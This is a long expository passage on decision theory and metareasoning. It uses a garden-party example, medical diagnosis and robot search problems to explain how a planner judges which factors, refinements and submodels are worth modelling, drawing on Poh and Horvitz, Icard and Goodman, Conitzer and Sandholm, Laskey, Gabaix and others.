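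A diagram can also rank some of the factors that pass. Suppose air pressure affects the party only through the weather. Knowing the weather is then worth at least as much as knowing the pressure, because a host who already knew the weather would gain nothing from the pressure. Poh and Horvitz (2013; first presented in 1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, prove this for any factor that separates another from the payoff, provided the decision affects neither. Along a chain of causes, the value of perfect information therefore never rises with distance from the payoff. If all the factors take the same effort to investigate, the host should start with the one nearest the payoff.

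None of this gives the size of the gain, and the test rules out few factors when almost everything is connected. In *From knowledge bases to decision models*, Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992) reviewed programs that built decision models automatically from a store of general knowledge. They thought excluding potentially relevant factors was perhaps the hardest part of the task. In medicine, some path of associations seems to link any event to any other.

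One of those programs, SUDO-PLANNER, dealt with this by starting from a coarse model. To advise on surgery for an abdominal aneurysm (a swelling in the body's main artery), it began with a single link between the size of the swelling and the patient's welfare. It then replaced this link with a more detailed path that included the risk of rupture. If the coarse model could determine the form of the best policy, such as operating above a certain size, the program didn't have to represent every harmful effect of surgery separately. But none of the programs that Wellman and colleagues describe explicitly calculated whether a further detail was worth the effort of adding it.

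### What a refinement is worth

Poh and Horvitz worked out how to do that calculation in the paper that introduced the party example. They distinguish three kinds of refinement. Quantitative refinement improves numbers already in the model, such as the chance of rain or the payoff of staying indoors. Conceptual refinement changes the distinctions in the model, for example by splitting rain into drizzle and downpour or adding the porch as a third place to hold the party. Structural refinement adds or removes factors that a probability depends on, such as the wind.

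In each case the planner doesn't yet know what the improved model will recommend, but it may have some idea of how much its estimates could change. The expected value of refinement (EVR) is

EVR = E[maxₖ μₖ] − maxₖ E[μₖ]

where μₖ is the expected payoff that the refined model will assign to action k. The formula has the same form as Howard's, with the outcome of some modelling work in place of a finding about the world.

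Suppose the host's 0.4 for the chance of rain is only a rough guess, and careful thought could lead to any figure from 0.3 to 0.5 with equal probability. The new figure has a 45% chance of being below the switch point of 0.39, in which case the host would move the party outdoors, for an average gain of 0.05. The refinement is therefore worth about 0.023, less than a tenth of the 0.258 for knowing the weather itself, because even a perfectly considered probability leaves the host unsure whether it will rain.

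The host may also be unsure how much the guests would enjoy being indoors. Poh and Horvitz assume that each of the two indoor payoffs could be up to 0.05 higher or lower than the current estimate. The expected payoff of staying in could then be anything from 0.56 to 0.66, and the host would change plans only if it fell below 0.60, the expected payoff of going outdoors. They report a value of 0.0273 for this refinement, but one of their integrals uses the wrong half of the probability distribution. With the distribution they state, the value is about 0.0043.

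To split rain into drizzle and downpour, the host has to judge the payoffs for each separately. Drizzle is less bad for an outdoor party than a downpour, so Poh and Horvitz give it an expected payoff of 0.10 instead of 0. This raises the expected payoff of going outdoors to 0.62, compared with 0.61 for indoors. Judging the payoffs more carefully could change the expected payoff to between 0.61 and 0.63 for outdoors, and to between 0.59 and 0.63 for indoors. The printed value of 0.3008 for this gain is impossible, because neither option can end up worth more than 0.63 and the host already expects 0.62. The correct figure is about 0.0008.

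The porch would be worth 0.614 on average, slightly less than going outdoors. Poh and Horvitz give the value of adding it as 0.0057. This is right for the distribution they draw, but that distribution is two and a half times as wide as their assumed payoffs allow. Those payoffs limit the porch's expected payoff to between 0.594 and 0.634, which makes adding it worth about 0.0011.

| Refinement | Best choice beforehand | Value as printed | Value recomputed |
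|---|---|---|---|
| Refining the chance of rain | Indoors, 0.61 | 0.0224 | 0.0227 |
| Refining the indoor payoffs | Indoors, 0.61 | 0.0273 | 0.0043 |
| Adding the porch | Outdoors, 0.62 | 0.0057 | 0.0011 |
| Splitting rain in two | Outdoors, 0.62 | 0.3008 | 0.0008 |

A host who trusted the printed figures would start by splitting rain into drizzle and downpour, which is the least valuable of the four changes. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't make the distinction useful here, since indoors is better than outdoors in both.

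The EVR also leaves out the value of thinking of the split in the first place, because a planner has to have the distinction in mind before it can calculate what refining it would be worth. A host who had never thought of drizzle would stay indoors for 0.61, when going outdoors was worth 0.62. Thinking of the distinction is therefore worth 0.01, over ten times the value in the table.

### Adding a factor that affects the probabilities

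The wind is a structural refinement, and its value depends on whether the host can observe it. Suppose strong and light wind are equally likely, and the chance of rain is 0.6 if the wind is strong and 0.2 if it is light. A host who can check the wind before deciding stays in when it is strong, with an expected value of 0.63, and goes out when it is light, with an expected value of 0.80. The average is 0.715, so including the wind is worth 0.105.

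If the host can't check the wind, the factor can still help by improving the estimate of the chance of rain. Suppose thinking about the season would lead the host to put the chance of strong wind at either 0.75 or 0.25, with equal probability. The chance of rain would then be 0.5 or 0.3. The host would stay in in the first case, with a value of 0.62, and go out in the second, with a value of 0.70. The average is 0.66, so the refinement would be worth 0.05. If thinking about the wind left the chance of rain at 0.4, it would be worth nothing.

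Both values are below the EVPI of 0.258, the upper limit on the value of any structural refinement. A planner can use this limit to rule out a whole group of factors at once. If knowing the weather for certain isn't worth the effort, neither is modelling the wind, the air pressure or anything else that only helps predict the weather.

The limit doesn't apply to new actions. Suppose the host could rent a tent that would make the party worth 1 in any weather. Adding the tent to the model would be worth 0.39, more than perfect knowledge of the weather.

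### Deciding what to refine next

The EVR has to be compared with the effort involved. Poh and Horvitz subtract two costs:

net value = EVR − cost of assessment − extra cost of solving the model

The assessment cost covers the time spent estimating new probabilities and payoffs. The solving cost is the extra computing time that a larger model usually needs. They expected the solving cost to be negligible when a human analyst builds the model with a client, because the interviews take far longer than the computing. It could matter much more for a program that builds a model for each decision and has to act quickly.

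The control procedure is the loop Russell and Wefald used for computations, applied to the net values of refinements. If 0.002 were deducted from the value of each refinement of the party model, the host would add the chance of rain first, for a net value of about 0.021.

Recalculating after each step matters because one refinement can change the value of another. If the chance of rain turns out to be 0.3, going outdoors is worth 0.70 and staying in can't be worth more than 0.65, so refining the indoor payoffs no longer has any value. The same is true if the chance of rain is 0.5, because staying in is then certainly better. The values in the table therefore can't be added together.

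The loop is also myopic, so Poh and Horvitz suggest checking pairs of refinements when no single one seems worthwhile. *Dynamic Construction and Refinement of Utility-Based Categorization Models*, by Poh, Fehling and Horvitz, extends the method to categories, which a planner can make more detailed or more abstract.

The hardest input to obtain is the probability distribution over what a refinement will reveal. Poh and Horvitz thought experienced analysts had reliable intuitions about this, and a program could collect statistics from models it had built. They had not yet tested either idea on real decisions.

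In *The Value of Relevance*, Korsan does without that distribution when deciding whether to model a dependency between two factors. The analyst first estimates how common each factor is by itself. Many different dependencies are consistent with those estimates, and each would give the planner some best payoff. Korsan uses the gap between the highest and lowest of these payoffs to measure how much the dependency could matter.

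In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for diabetes, which 10% of patients have. Glucose in the urine occurs in 9.9% of patients and a "blue toe" in 0.68%. A doctor who ignores both signs has an expected payoff of 9. Considering both could raise this to at most 10, considering only glucose to at most 9.99, and considering only blue toe to at most 9.07. Blue toe adds so little because it is too rare to identify more than a small share of the patients with diabetes, however closely the two were linked.

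A model that already includes glucose could gain only 0.01 from the link between blue toe and diabetes, while one that already includes blue toe could gain 0.93 from the glucose link (Korsan prints 0.97). Korsan then solved the model with the full set of probabilities and found that leaving out blue toe made no measurable difference. The method is only practical for small models, because it compares every possible combination of links, and each new link doubles the number. Korsan accepted this on the grounds that computing takes few resources compared with questioning experts.

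### Choosing part of a larger model

A person deciding what to do often has the opposite problem from a host with a two-line table. They already know a great deal, and need to work out how little of it they can use. Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, treat this as the choice of a submodel, which leaves out some of the factors in a larger model. The best submodel is the one that minimises

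KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*)

Here P is the full model's prediction about the question, P\* is the submodel's prediction, and c is the cost of using the submodel, such as a fixed amount for each factor. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far P\* is from P, and is zero when they agree. Any factor that the evidence separates from the question increases c without improving the prediction, so it drops out immediately, as it does in the graphical test.

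The first example is a weather model. The air pressure each day is either high or low, with a 90% chance of staying the same the next day. Nobody sees the pressure directly, but the sky indicates it correctly 80% of the time. This is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes step by step and can be observed only through imperfect signs. Every earlier day carries some information about tomorrow, so the full model extends infinitely into the past.

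Suppose every day so far has been sunny. A planner that considers only today would put the chance of high pressure tomorrow at 74%. Including yesterday raises this to 84%, and including the day before raises it to 86%. Using the entire past would give 87%. Adding yesterday reduces the error by about 0.07 bits, and adding the day before reduces it by less than 0.01 bits. If each added day must reduce the error by at least 0.02 bits to be worth including, the planner should include only today and yesterday.

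Icard and Goodman varied how quickly the pressure tended to change. With a penalty of 0.02 for each day included, the best submodel contained one day when the pressure changed quickly and about three when it changed slowly. With any penalty above 0.148, one day was best at every speed they tried. A lower penalty makes it worthwhile to include earlier days, but the best number of days is finite for any penalty above zero, because the remaining error eventually becomes smaller than the penalty for another day. *The Causal Frame Problem* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about how people could find the relevant part of their causal knowledge. Even if that part is infinitely large, they may need to consult very little of it for a good enough answer.

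This result depends on how quickly old information loses its relevance. In the weather model, the planner learns less from each day further back than from the day after it. A factor that strongly affects the decision from several steps away wouldn't lose relevance in this way.

In the second example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, which suggests that she is going cycling and so probably has her bicycle with her. However, she may be wearing them because she has lost her usual gloves. A planner that leaves out this possibility will be too confident that she has the bicycle. In one version, the probability that she has it is 0.673 in the full model and 0.955 in the submodel that omits the lost gloves.

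Icard and Goodman then asked how much the error would matter to a planner that has to guess whether Mary has her bicycle, with a payoff of 1 for being right. They assumed that the planner bases its guess on a single case drawn at random from its model, rather than calculating the exact probability. Over more than seven million combinations of probabilities, ignoring the lost gloves lowered the expected payoff by an average of only 0.024. On average, the factor would be worth including only if it required very little extra computation.

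In some cases the planner did better without the added factor. With the figures above, a planner that uses the full model imagines the bicycle 67.3% of the time and guesses correctly 56% of the time. With the submodel, it imagines the bicycle 95.5% of the time and guesses correctly about 66% of the time, because the submodel's overconfidence happens to make up for the planner's crude way of choosing. A planner that picked the more likely answer would be right 67.3% of the time with either model. So the factor has negative value for the first planner and no value for the second, and the difference comes entirely from how they turn a model into an action.

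The value of a factor also depends on the question the planner has to answer. Suppose an effect has two independent possible causes. The first is present half the time, the second is always present, and each produces the effect with probability 0.5 when present. If a planner ignores the second cause and knows that the first is present, it will give the effect a probability of 0.5, but the true probability is 0.75. If it sees the effect and has to judge whether the first cause was present, it will be certain that it was, but the true probability is 0.6. Leaving out an alternative cause is therefore often more dangerous in diagnosis than in prediction, at least for planners that calculate the probabilities accurately. People do neglect alternative causes more when they are predicting than when they are diagnosing.

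Icard and Goodman say their analysis takes a "god's eye" point of view. Someone who already has the full model can measure how much worse each submodel is, but a planner that did this for every decision would use up the computation that the submodel was meant to save. Icard and Goodman leave open how a mind could find the right submodel in time to use it.

### Simplifying a task in order to plan

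So far the model has been a source of predictions, and the choice has been between a few actions. When a planner has to find a whole sequence of actions, leaving things out also makes the search easier. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified version of a task a construal. It contains some of the task's causes and effects, such as the fact that walking into the couch will stop you, and omits the rest. They define its value as

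VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for value of representation. π_c is the best plan for the construal c, a simplified version of the task, and U(π_c) is the payoff from following that plan in the real task. C(c) is the cost of the construal, which in the main model is the number of causes and effects it includes.

A plan can look excellent in a construal and still fail. Suppose someone wants to cross a living room quickly, and loses 1 for every second it takes and another 1 for every object they include in the construal. The direct route takes 10 seconds, but the couch is in the way, and bumping into any piece of furniture adds 20 seconds. Going around the couch takes 12 seconds. The table below gives the value of each construal in two versions of the room. In the first, the coffee table is in a far corner. In the second, it is beside the couch and blocks the way around, so the quickest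 clear route takes 15 seconds.

| Objects in the construal | Coffee table in the corner | Coffee table beside the couch |
|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | −30 |
| Couch | −13 | −33 |
| Coffee table | −31 | −31 |
| Couch and coffee table | −14 | −17 |

In the first room, the person should represent the couch and ignore the coffee table, which is just as solid but doesn't affect the route. In the second room, representing either object alone is worse than representing neither, but representing both is far better. As in the two-coin problem, a planner that added objects one at a time would add neither, and it would walk into the couch.

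Researchers have applied the same trade-off to driving. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), a driver who wants to overtake should represent both the car in front and the car in the passing lane, because a plan that ignored the second might end in a crash. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives bike paths as an example of a detail the driver can leave out, because a model without them is simpler and ranks the available plans in the same way. The rankings would presumably differ on a road where cyclists cross in front of the cars.

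The payoff term can also measure the accuracy of predictions. For tasks in which people judge how objects will move, *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) compares the predictions of a simulation that includes only some of the objects with those of one that includes them all. The cost term is again the number of objects included.

Ho and colleagues avoid the problem in the second room by checking every possible construal. Their main experiment used mazes with seven obstacles, which gives 128 combinations. Their program found the best plan for each combination, then calculated how well that plan would work in the real maze. The number of combinations doubles with each added obstacle, so 30 obstacles would give more than a billion. Ho and colleagues use the calculation as a standard for judging which obstacles people ought to notice, and say it doesn't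 describe how people choose a construal.

A program that has to build its own models needs a cheaper method. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, estimate the value of a new element by trying it out. The element might be a new category of object or a rule about what some action does. The program looks for goals that it can't currently achieve but might achieve with the new element, plans for a sample of them, and carries out the plans. The element's score is

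V(σ) = q(σ) · Σ [p(g | M + σ) − p(g | M)] − λ·c(σ)

where σ is the new element, q(σ) is an estimate of how likely it is to be valid, and M is the current model. The sum runs over the sampled goals g, and p is the success rate that the program observed for each. The last term is the element's cost, multiplied by a weight λ.

If an element is 90% likely to be valid and raises the success rate from 0 to 0.8 on one goal and from 0 to 0.5 on another, the first part of the score is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 1.17. The program should add the element if its weighted cost is less than 1.17 and the successes are reliable. It also tests goals it could already achieve, in case the new element makes them harder.

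This replaces the planner's guess about what a refinement will reveal with evidence from actual attempts. But like the myopic estimate, the score can lead the program to reject two elements that are useful only together.

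## Judging a factor's worth before modelling it

Including the wind was worth 0.105 to the party host, but calculating that figure required knowing how likely rain is in a strong wind and in a light one. A host who already knew this would have done most of the work of modelling the wind. To apply the rule about factors, the planner must estimate a factor's worth while still knowing little about it, which causes three problems. Making the estimate takes effort, so the planner has to decide how much effort to make. The calculation can be harder than the decision it is meant to help with. The planner also can't estimate the worth of a factor it has never thought of.

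### Deciding how to decide

A host deciding where to hold a party must also decide whether to model the wind first, and before that whether to estimate the value of modelling it, and so on. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, calls the original problem P and the same problem with deliberation cost included F(P). As in a metalevel decision process, solving F(P) means balancing the benefit of further thought against its cost.

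F(P) is often more complicated than P, so it is unclear how a planner that can't solve P could solve F(P). Solving F(P) also takes effort, and accounting for that effort requires a further problem, F(F(P)), and so on without end. Conlisk sees no reason to think such sequences will often converge, and concludes that something other than optimisation, such as learning or adaptation, has to end them. He advises economists to study P and F(P) and, at least to begin with, ignore the rest.

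In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) argues that the regress can converge. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100, or choose an action that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know what that information implies. It could test the number on a computer. It might not know how long the test would take, so it could also buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language. Each option brings more uncertainty, which the agent has further options for resolving.

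Lipman looks for a complete set of options, meaning one that already includes every way of resolving the planner's uncertainty about the options in it. Going through all the finite levels of the regress usually doesn't produce such a set, because a procedure that uses a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on through every level belongs to none of them and appears as a new option at the limit. Lipman proves that the sequence always reaches a complete set if it continues far enough beyond the finite levels. The finite levels are enough if the planner can take only a limited number of steps and each computation has finitely many possible results and can resolve only finitely many aspects of the uncertainty. A computer with a deadline presumably meets these conditions.

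A theorist goes through this sequence to describe the planner's options, but the planner doesn't have to. It takes the option that looks best to it, which may be to think further. A theorist can therefore consistently describe a planner with limited rationality as choosing the procedure it considers best. However, Lipman accepts that the planner's view of what is best "may be seriously flawed", and his proof doesn't show how to construct the complete set. A planner could fit his description and still assign zero value to modelling the wind.

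He also expects a problem's layout to affect the choice. Someone with 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second on the list is always better than the first, but might not if the better one were in row 20,000. A planner may likewise overlook a factor because of where it appears in the list of candidates.

In practice, planners often stop the regress by habit. A host who always checks the forecast and nothing else never has to decide whether to estimate the value of modelling the wind. Whether the habit is good depends on where it came from. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict how well each strategy will perform, and use these predictions to choose the one that best balances benefit and effort. Evolution could shape habits in a similar way over many generations, although Lipman notes that evolutionary models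 still must make assumptions about behaviour.

According to Conlisk, experience leads a planner to the right amount of deliberation only under delicate conditions. The planner must face a long series of problems, all complex enough for the effort of deliberating to matter. The best amount of deliberation must be the same for each problem, and the planner must find it. These conditions seem plausible for the weather at a host's twentieth garden party, but much less so for a factor that has mattered once or never.

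Philosophers have also asked whether it can be rational to stop without a justification. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) reviews two replies. One is to weaken the norms of rationality, and the other is to judge behaviour by the deliberation that led to it. Either reply might excuse the planner for stopping, but would not make its estimates more accurate.

### How hard the calculation is

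Even a planner that stops at F(P) may be unable to solve it. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove this for three kinds of problem. In the first, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. Its program can improve the routes in any city, and the company knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save there. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city instead.

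Dividing the time optimally is NP-complete, so researchers generally believe that no fast method solves every case. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this by showing that the company's problem is at least as hard as packing a bag with items of different sizes and values. The problem becomes easy if every hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before, because the company can then give each hour to whichever city would benefit most. They point out that many programs don't behave like this. Some have a set-up phase in which nothing improves, and others stall until they switch to a different method. Modelling a new factor probably has a set-up phase too, since the wind was no use to the host until they knew how it affected the rain.

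In the second problem, the planner has several options and too little time to investigate them all. A robot can dig at one of three sites or choose not to dig. Not digging is worth 1. Site A has gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8. Site B has silver, worth 3, and site C has copper, worth 2, each with probability 1/2. An empty site is worth 0. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units and the copper test takes two, and both are always right. The gold test also takes two units but is right only 14 times in 15.

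The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it tests for gold next, because only gold could be better. If it doesn't find silver, it tests for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best plan that starts with gold. With three sites, the robot can compare all the plans. In general, choosing what to test first is NP-hard, even if each option allows only one test with two possible results.

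The third problem is to identify the state of the world. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A mistake would destroy the robot, so it has to be certain before it climbs or jumps. One of its three tests is to drop a small object and listen for it to land. This test alone never identifies the gap, so it is worthless if the robot has time for only one test. If the robot has time for two, it is best to drop the object first, which has an expected value of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other tests. As with the two coins, a myopic planner would miss the value of this first step.

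Finding the best sequence of tests is NP-hard even if the state of the world determines the answer to every test. If the answers can vary, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder.

Conitzer and Sandholm's results concern the worst cases, and they say the results are not an argument against metareasoning. A method could still be fast on most of the problems a planner meets, or get close to the best answer on all of them. The results also assume a fixed limit on deliberation, whereas the rule about factors penalizes each step. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how hard that version is. Researchers have mostly worked around the difficulty of metareasoning. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies assumed greedy or approximate solutions, or kept to small problems.

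Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, treat time spent on metareasoning as something to be budgeted. They divide a planner's total time into three parts:

t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ

where tₑ is the time spent solving the problem, tₘ is the time spent planning how to solve it, and tₘₘ is the time spent working out how to divide the other two. They start with a planner that decides only when to stop. An answer computed for t seconds is worth 1 − e^(−0.1t), and each second of delay subtracts 0.04. The planner should stop after 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the penalty for delay doubles, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, for a net value of only 0.02.

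They then let the planner spend time on finding a faster way to solve the problem. In a simple case of one of their models, the net value is

1 − 1/((k + l·tₘ)·tₑ) − c·(tₑ + tₘ)

where k is the initial speed of solving, l is the speed gained from each second of planning, and c is the penalty per second. This leaves out tₘₘ, which is a small constant. Suppose k is 1 and c is 0.008. If l is also 1, the planner should plan for 4 seconds and solve for 5, which raises the net value from 0.821 to 0.888. If l is 0.1, it should plan for only 0.8 seconds and solve for 10.8, and the net value rises by less than 0.001. How much metareasoning is worth therefore depends heavily on how much it speeds up the rest.

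Horvitz and Breese solve these equations in advance, so a planner only has to put its figures into a formula. This takes a short, fixed time, and the regress stops there. But before doing any planning, the planner still needs to know l, which represents how useful that planning will be.

A planner can learn to estimate a factor's worth from practice. A learned policy, like the one for the tornado simulations, does most of its computing during training and then needs little for each estimate. If training takes as much computing as 10,000 ordinary decisions, it adds the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary decisions to each decision when the policy is used ten times, but only a hundredth of one when it is used a million times. Training is therefore most worthwhile for a planner that faces many similar problems. The estimates can be badly wrong on unfamiliar problems, because a factor that never mattered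 in training will probably get an estimate close to zero even if it matters now.

### Factors the planner has never thought of

Economists have studied planners that are unaware of some possibilities. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) defines the value of awareness as the improvement in expected payoff when a planner takes all possible states of the world into account. Suppose a growing season is equally likely to be wet or dry. A farmer who prepares entirely for one kind of season earns 2 if it comes and nothing if it doesn't.

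A farmer who has never thought of a dry season prepares for a wet one and earns 1 on average. A farmer who is aware of both can prepare for both and earn y in either season. One who also knows which season is coming earns 2. The value of awareness is y − 1 and the value of information is 2 − y, so they add up to 1 whatever y is.

If the farmer has to divide one field between two crops, y is 1, so awareness alone is worth nothing and knowing the season is worth 1. If a hardy crop does almost equally well in both seasons, y is close to 2, and nearly all of the value comes from awareness. So overlooking a possibility is most harmful when it would have been easy to prepare for.

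The unaware farmer can't calculate any of this. As far as this farmer knows, the season will be wet and the income will be 2, so the EVPI of the season is zero. The gain from discovering a new possibility can exceed the EVPI, just as the value of adding a new action can.

The loss also depends on the form unawareness takes. A farmer who has never thought about how seasons differ might consider only plans that pay the same in all of them. That farmer would choose to earn y, so without a forecast, becoming aware of dry seasons would add nothing.

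Unawareness can also make information harmful. In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis (2015) studies a planner that has correct beliefs about everything it is aware of and understands its own actions and payoffs. The planner's awareness varies, and it misinterprets the information carried by this variation. As a result, it can do worse with more information, contrary to Good's theorem.

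Planners may suspect that they are missing something. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) develops a theory of decision makers who expect that they may one day learn things they can't currently imagine. Such a planner could keep some money in reserve, but it couldn't compare the value of modelling drought with that of modelling pests if it had thought of neither.

### Watching a small model for signs of failure

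A planner could instead begin with a small model and widen it when it starts to fail. Standard Bayesian theory gives little help with this. According to *Towards a theory of small worlds* (Lehner and Laskey, 1993), the theory's axioms imply that a planner's beliefs are consistent across everything it might consider, so the planner would have no need to build or revise small models. *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds* (Laskey and Lehner, 1994) therefore treats building and revising these models as a separate decision problem.

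Laskey (2013; first presented in 1991), in *Conflict and Surprise*, had already proposed a way to monitor a model. Let ε be the small prior probability that a case falls outside the model. After the planner sees evidence e, the odds that this has happened are

ε*/(1 − ε*) = ε/(1 − ε) · Pᵒ(e)/Pᵃ(e)

where ε* is the updated probability, Pᵃ(e) is the probability of the evidence according to the current model, and Pᵒ(e) is its probability if the model doesn't apply. The planner can't calculate Pᵒ(e) without working out what else might be going on, which is the effort that the small model was supposed to save.

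Laskey suggests comparing the current model with a "straw model", a crude alternative that nobody takes seriously but that is likely to fit better if something is wrong with the current model. One simple straw model treats all the pieces of evidence as independent. If the current model is right, there is a less than 2⁻ᴷ chance that a straw model chosen in advance will make the evidence more than 2ᴷ times as probable as the current model does. A large ratio between the two probabilities is therefore a warning that the current model may be wrong.

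Suppose a medical program assumes that each patient has either disease A or disease B, with equal probability. Each disease has two typical signs, which 99% of patients with that disease have and only 1% of patients with the other disease have. Among patients with the same disease, the signs are independent. If a patient arrives with all four signs, the program gives this combination a probability of about 1 in 10,200. Half of all patients have any given sign, so the straw model, which treats the signs as independent across all patients, gives it a probability of 1 in 16, about 638 times as high. If the program's model is right, a ratio this large should turn up in fewer than 1 in 638 patients.

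If the prior chance of a case outside the model was 1 in 1,000, and the straw model happened to describe such cases correctly, that chance would now be about 39%, and it would be sensible to call a doctor. But the ratio would be the same if the patient had both diseases, had a third disease with all four signs, or had been given someone else's test results. Each of these would require a different addition to the model, and the size of the surprise doesn't help to choose between them.

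Monitoring can also miss an omitted factor, because it detects one only when the factor produces evidence that is unlikely under the current model. Suppose a third disease causes only the two signs typical of A. The program would then diagnose A with near certainty, and the straw model would fit worse than the program's own model, so monitoring would not reveal the missing disease.

Surprising evidence may also come from a rare case that the model already covers. If the program allowed for patients with both diseases but treated them as very uncommon, a further test that points to both could show that the patient is one of them. Laskey recommends looking closely at such cases anyway, because the model's builders may have paid little attention to them.

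A planner that faces the same kind of problem repeatedly can get more specific hints. *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* (Laskey, 2013; first presented in 1992) describes a way to reject a model without naming an alternative. The planner scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It then compares its average score with the average expected if the model were right.

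Suppose the host predicts a 40% chance of rain every day, which is correct on average, but the chance is 60% in a strong wind and 20% in a light one, and each wind is equally common. With base-2 logarithms, the expected score is −0.97, and the average over all days is also −0.97, so the overall average doesn't reveal a problem. On windy days the average is −1.09, and on calm days it is −0.85. These differences suggest that the model needs a link between wind and rain. But the host can find them only by recording the wind, and someone who had never thought of the wind would have no reason to record it. If the host records many variables, some will also show misleading differences by chance.

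Once a model has failed, the planner has to search for a better one. In *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013; first presented in 1992), a planner keeps a current model, compares it with one alternative at a time, and switches whenever the alternative is more probable given all the evidence so far. Its predictions eventually match those of the larger model it couldn't compute, as long as one of the models it can search is correct and it returns to each of them infinitely often. The planner must also remember all past evidence to test each new alternative. Laskey notes that real forecasters have limited time, and that good short-term predictions depend on good clues about which model to try next.

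A model can therefore stay narrow even when widening it would be worthwhile. A planner that underestimates a factor's value leaves it out and may never find out what it lost. Overestimates also occur, but they are easier to correct because the planner adds the factor to its model and can then see that it makes little difference. Higher stakes do not automatically correct an underestimate. If every income in the farming example were a thousand times larger, the unaware farmer would still put the value of knowing the season at zero and would keep preparing for rain until the first drought.

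## What higher stakes, cheaper computing and longer horizons do to the model

If a planner has good estimates of each factor's value and the computing needed to include it, then in the simplest case its model can only widen as the stakes rise, computing gets cheaper or the horizon lengthens. This case rests on several assumptions, and dropping them can make the model widen more slowly, widen suddenly or stop widening.

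### The simplest case

As an illustration, assume that each factor improves the decision by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the model, and has a fixed price. Let vᵢ be the value of factor i at some starting level of stakes, pᵢ its price, and s the number of times higher the stakes are now. The planner includes factor i when

s·vᵢ > pᵢ

A factor that meets this condition will still meet it if s rises or pᵢ falls, so either change can only add factors to the model. Doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving every pᵢ.

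Refining the party model was worth about 0.0227 for the chance of rain, 0.0043 for the indoor payoffs, 0.0011 for the porch and 0.0008 for splitting rain into drizzle and downpour. If a refinement must be worth more than 0.005 to justify making it, only the chance of rain qualifies. If every payoff doubles and that threshold stays fixed, the indoor payoffs qualify too. The porch qualifies at about 4.4 times the original stakes and the split at 6 times, so at ten times the stakes the host should make all four refinements. With the figures that Poh and Horvitz printed, all four would have qualified at the original stakes, so an error in estimating values can add as much detail to a model as a tenfold rise in stakes.

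The party refinements aren't really independent, because each one can change the value of the others. The assumption holds exactly in a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix. Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, considers someone whose best action depends a little on each of perhaps 10,000 things, from their own wealth to demographic trends in China and new discoveries of copper. The loss is half the square of the distance between the action taken and the best one. If the factors are uncorrelated, leaving out factor i adds

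½·μᵢ²·σᵢ²

to the average loss, where μᵢ is how far the best action moves when the factor changes by one unit, and σᵢ is the factor's standard deviation. These losses simply add up, so the person can judge each factor separately.

### How fast the model widens

The simple rule gives the direction of the change but not its speed, which depends on how value is spread across the factors. Suppose every factor takes the same amount of computation to model. In one case, the most valuable factor is worth 1/2 at the starting stakes, and each later factor is worth half as much as the one before. In another, value falls with the square of rank, so the factors are worth 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

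| Stakes divided by price | Each factor worth half the last | Value falls with the square of rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 factors | 31 factors |
| 1,000,000 | 19 factors | about 1,000 factors |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29 factors | about 31,600 factors |

Each thousandfold rise in the ratio adds ten factors to the model in the first world and multiplies the number of factors by about 32 in the second. At a ratio of 1,000, both models might seem fairly narrow, and an observer who saw only that case would have little warning of how much their sizes would later differ.

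Icard and Goodman's weather model resembles the first world, because each earlier day adds much less than the day after it. Reducing the penalty per day from 0.02 bits to 0.00002 bits would raise the best number of days only from two to five.

The number of factors in a model can also grow only so fast. A planner includes a factor only if it is worth at least as much as the computing it takes, so the number of included factors times the value of the computing each one takes can't exceed the factors' total value. Gabaix derives a limit of this kind for his model. If the total value of all possible factors is finite, then in the long run the number included can grow at most in proportion to the stakes. In both columns of the table it grows much more slowly.

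### How long the model will be used

A planner often does the work of adding a factor once and then uses the wider model many times. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* Their learner sees numbers from 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1, with some labels flipped at random. It predicts each label before seeing it, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. At first it considers only rules that assign 1 to every number above some threshold. It can accept a penalty to add rules that switch back to 0 above a second, higher threshold.

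Let p be the probability that the richer model is needed and H the number of predictions left. Let Δ be the payoff lost at each step by not having the richer model when it is needed, and δ the payoff lost at each step by using it when it isn't. Adding it is worth

H·[pΔ − (1 − p)δ] − price

which is positive when

p > (price/H + δ)/(Δ + δ)

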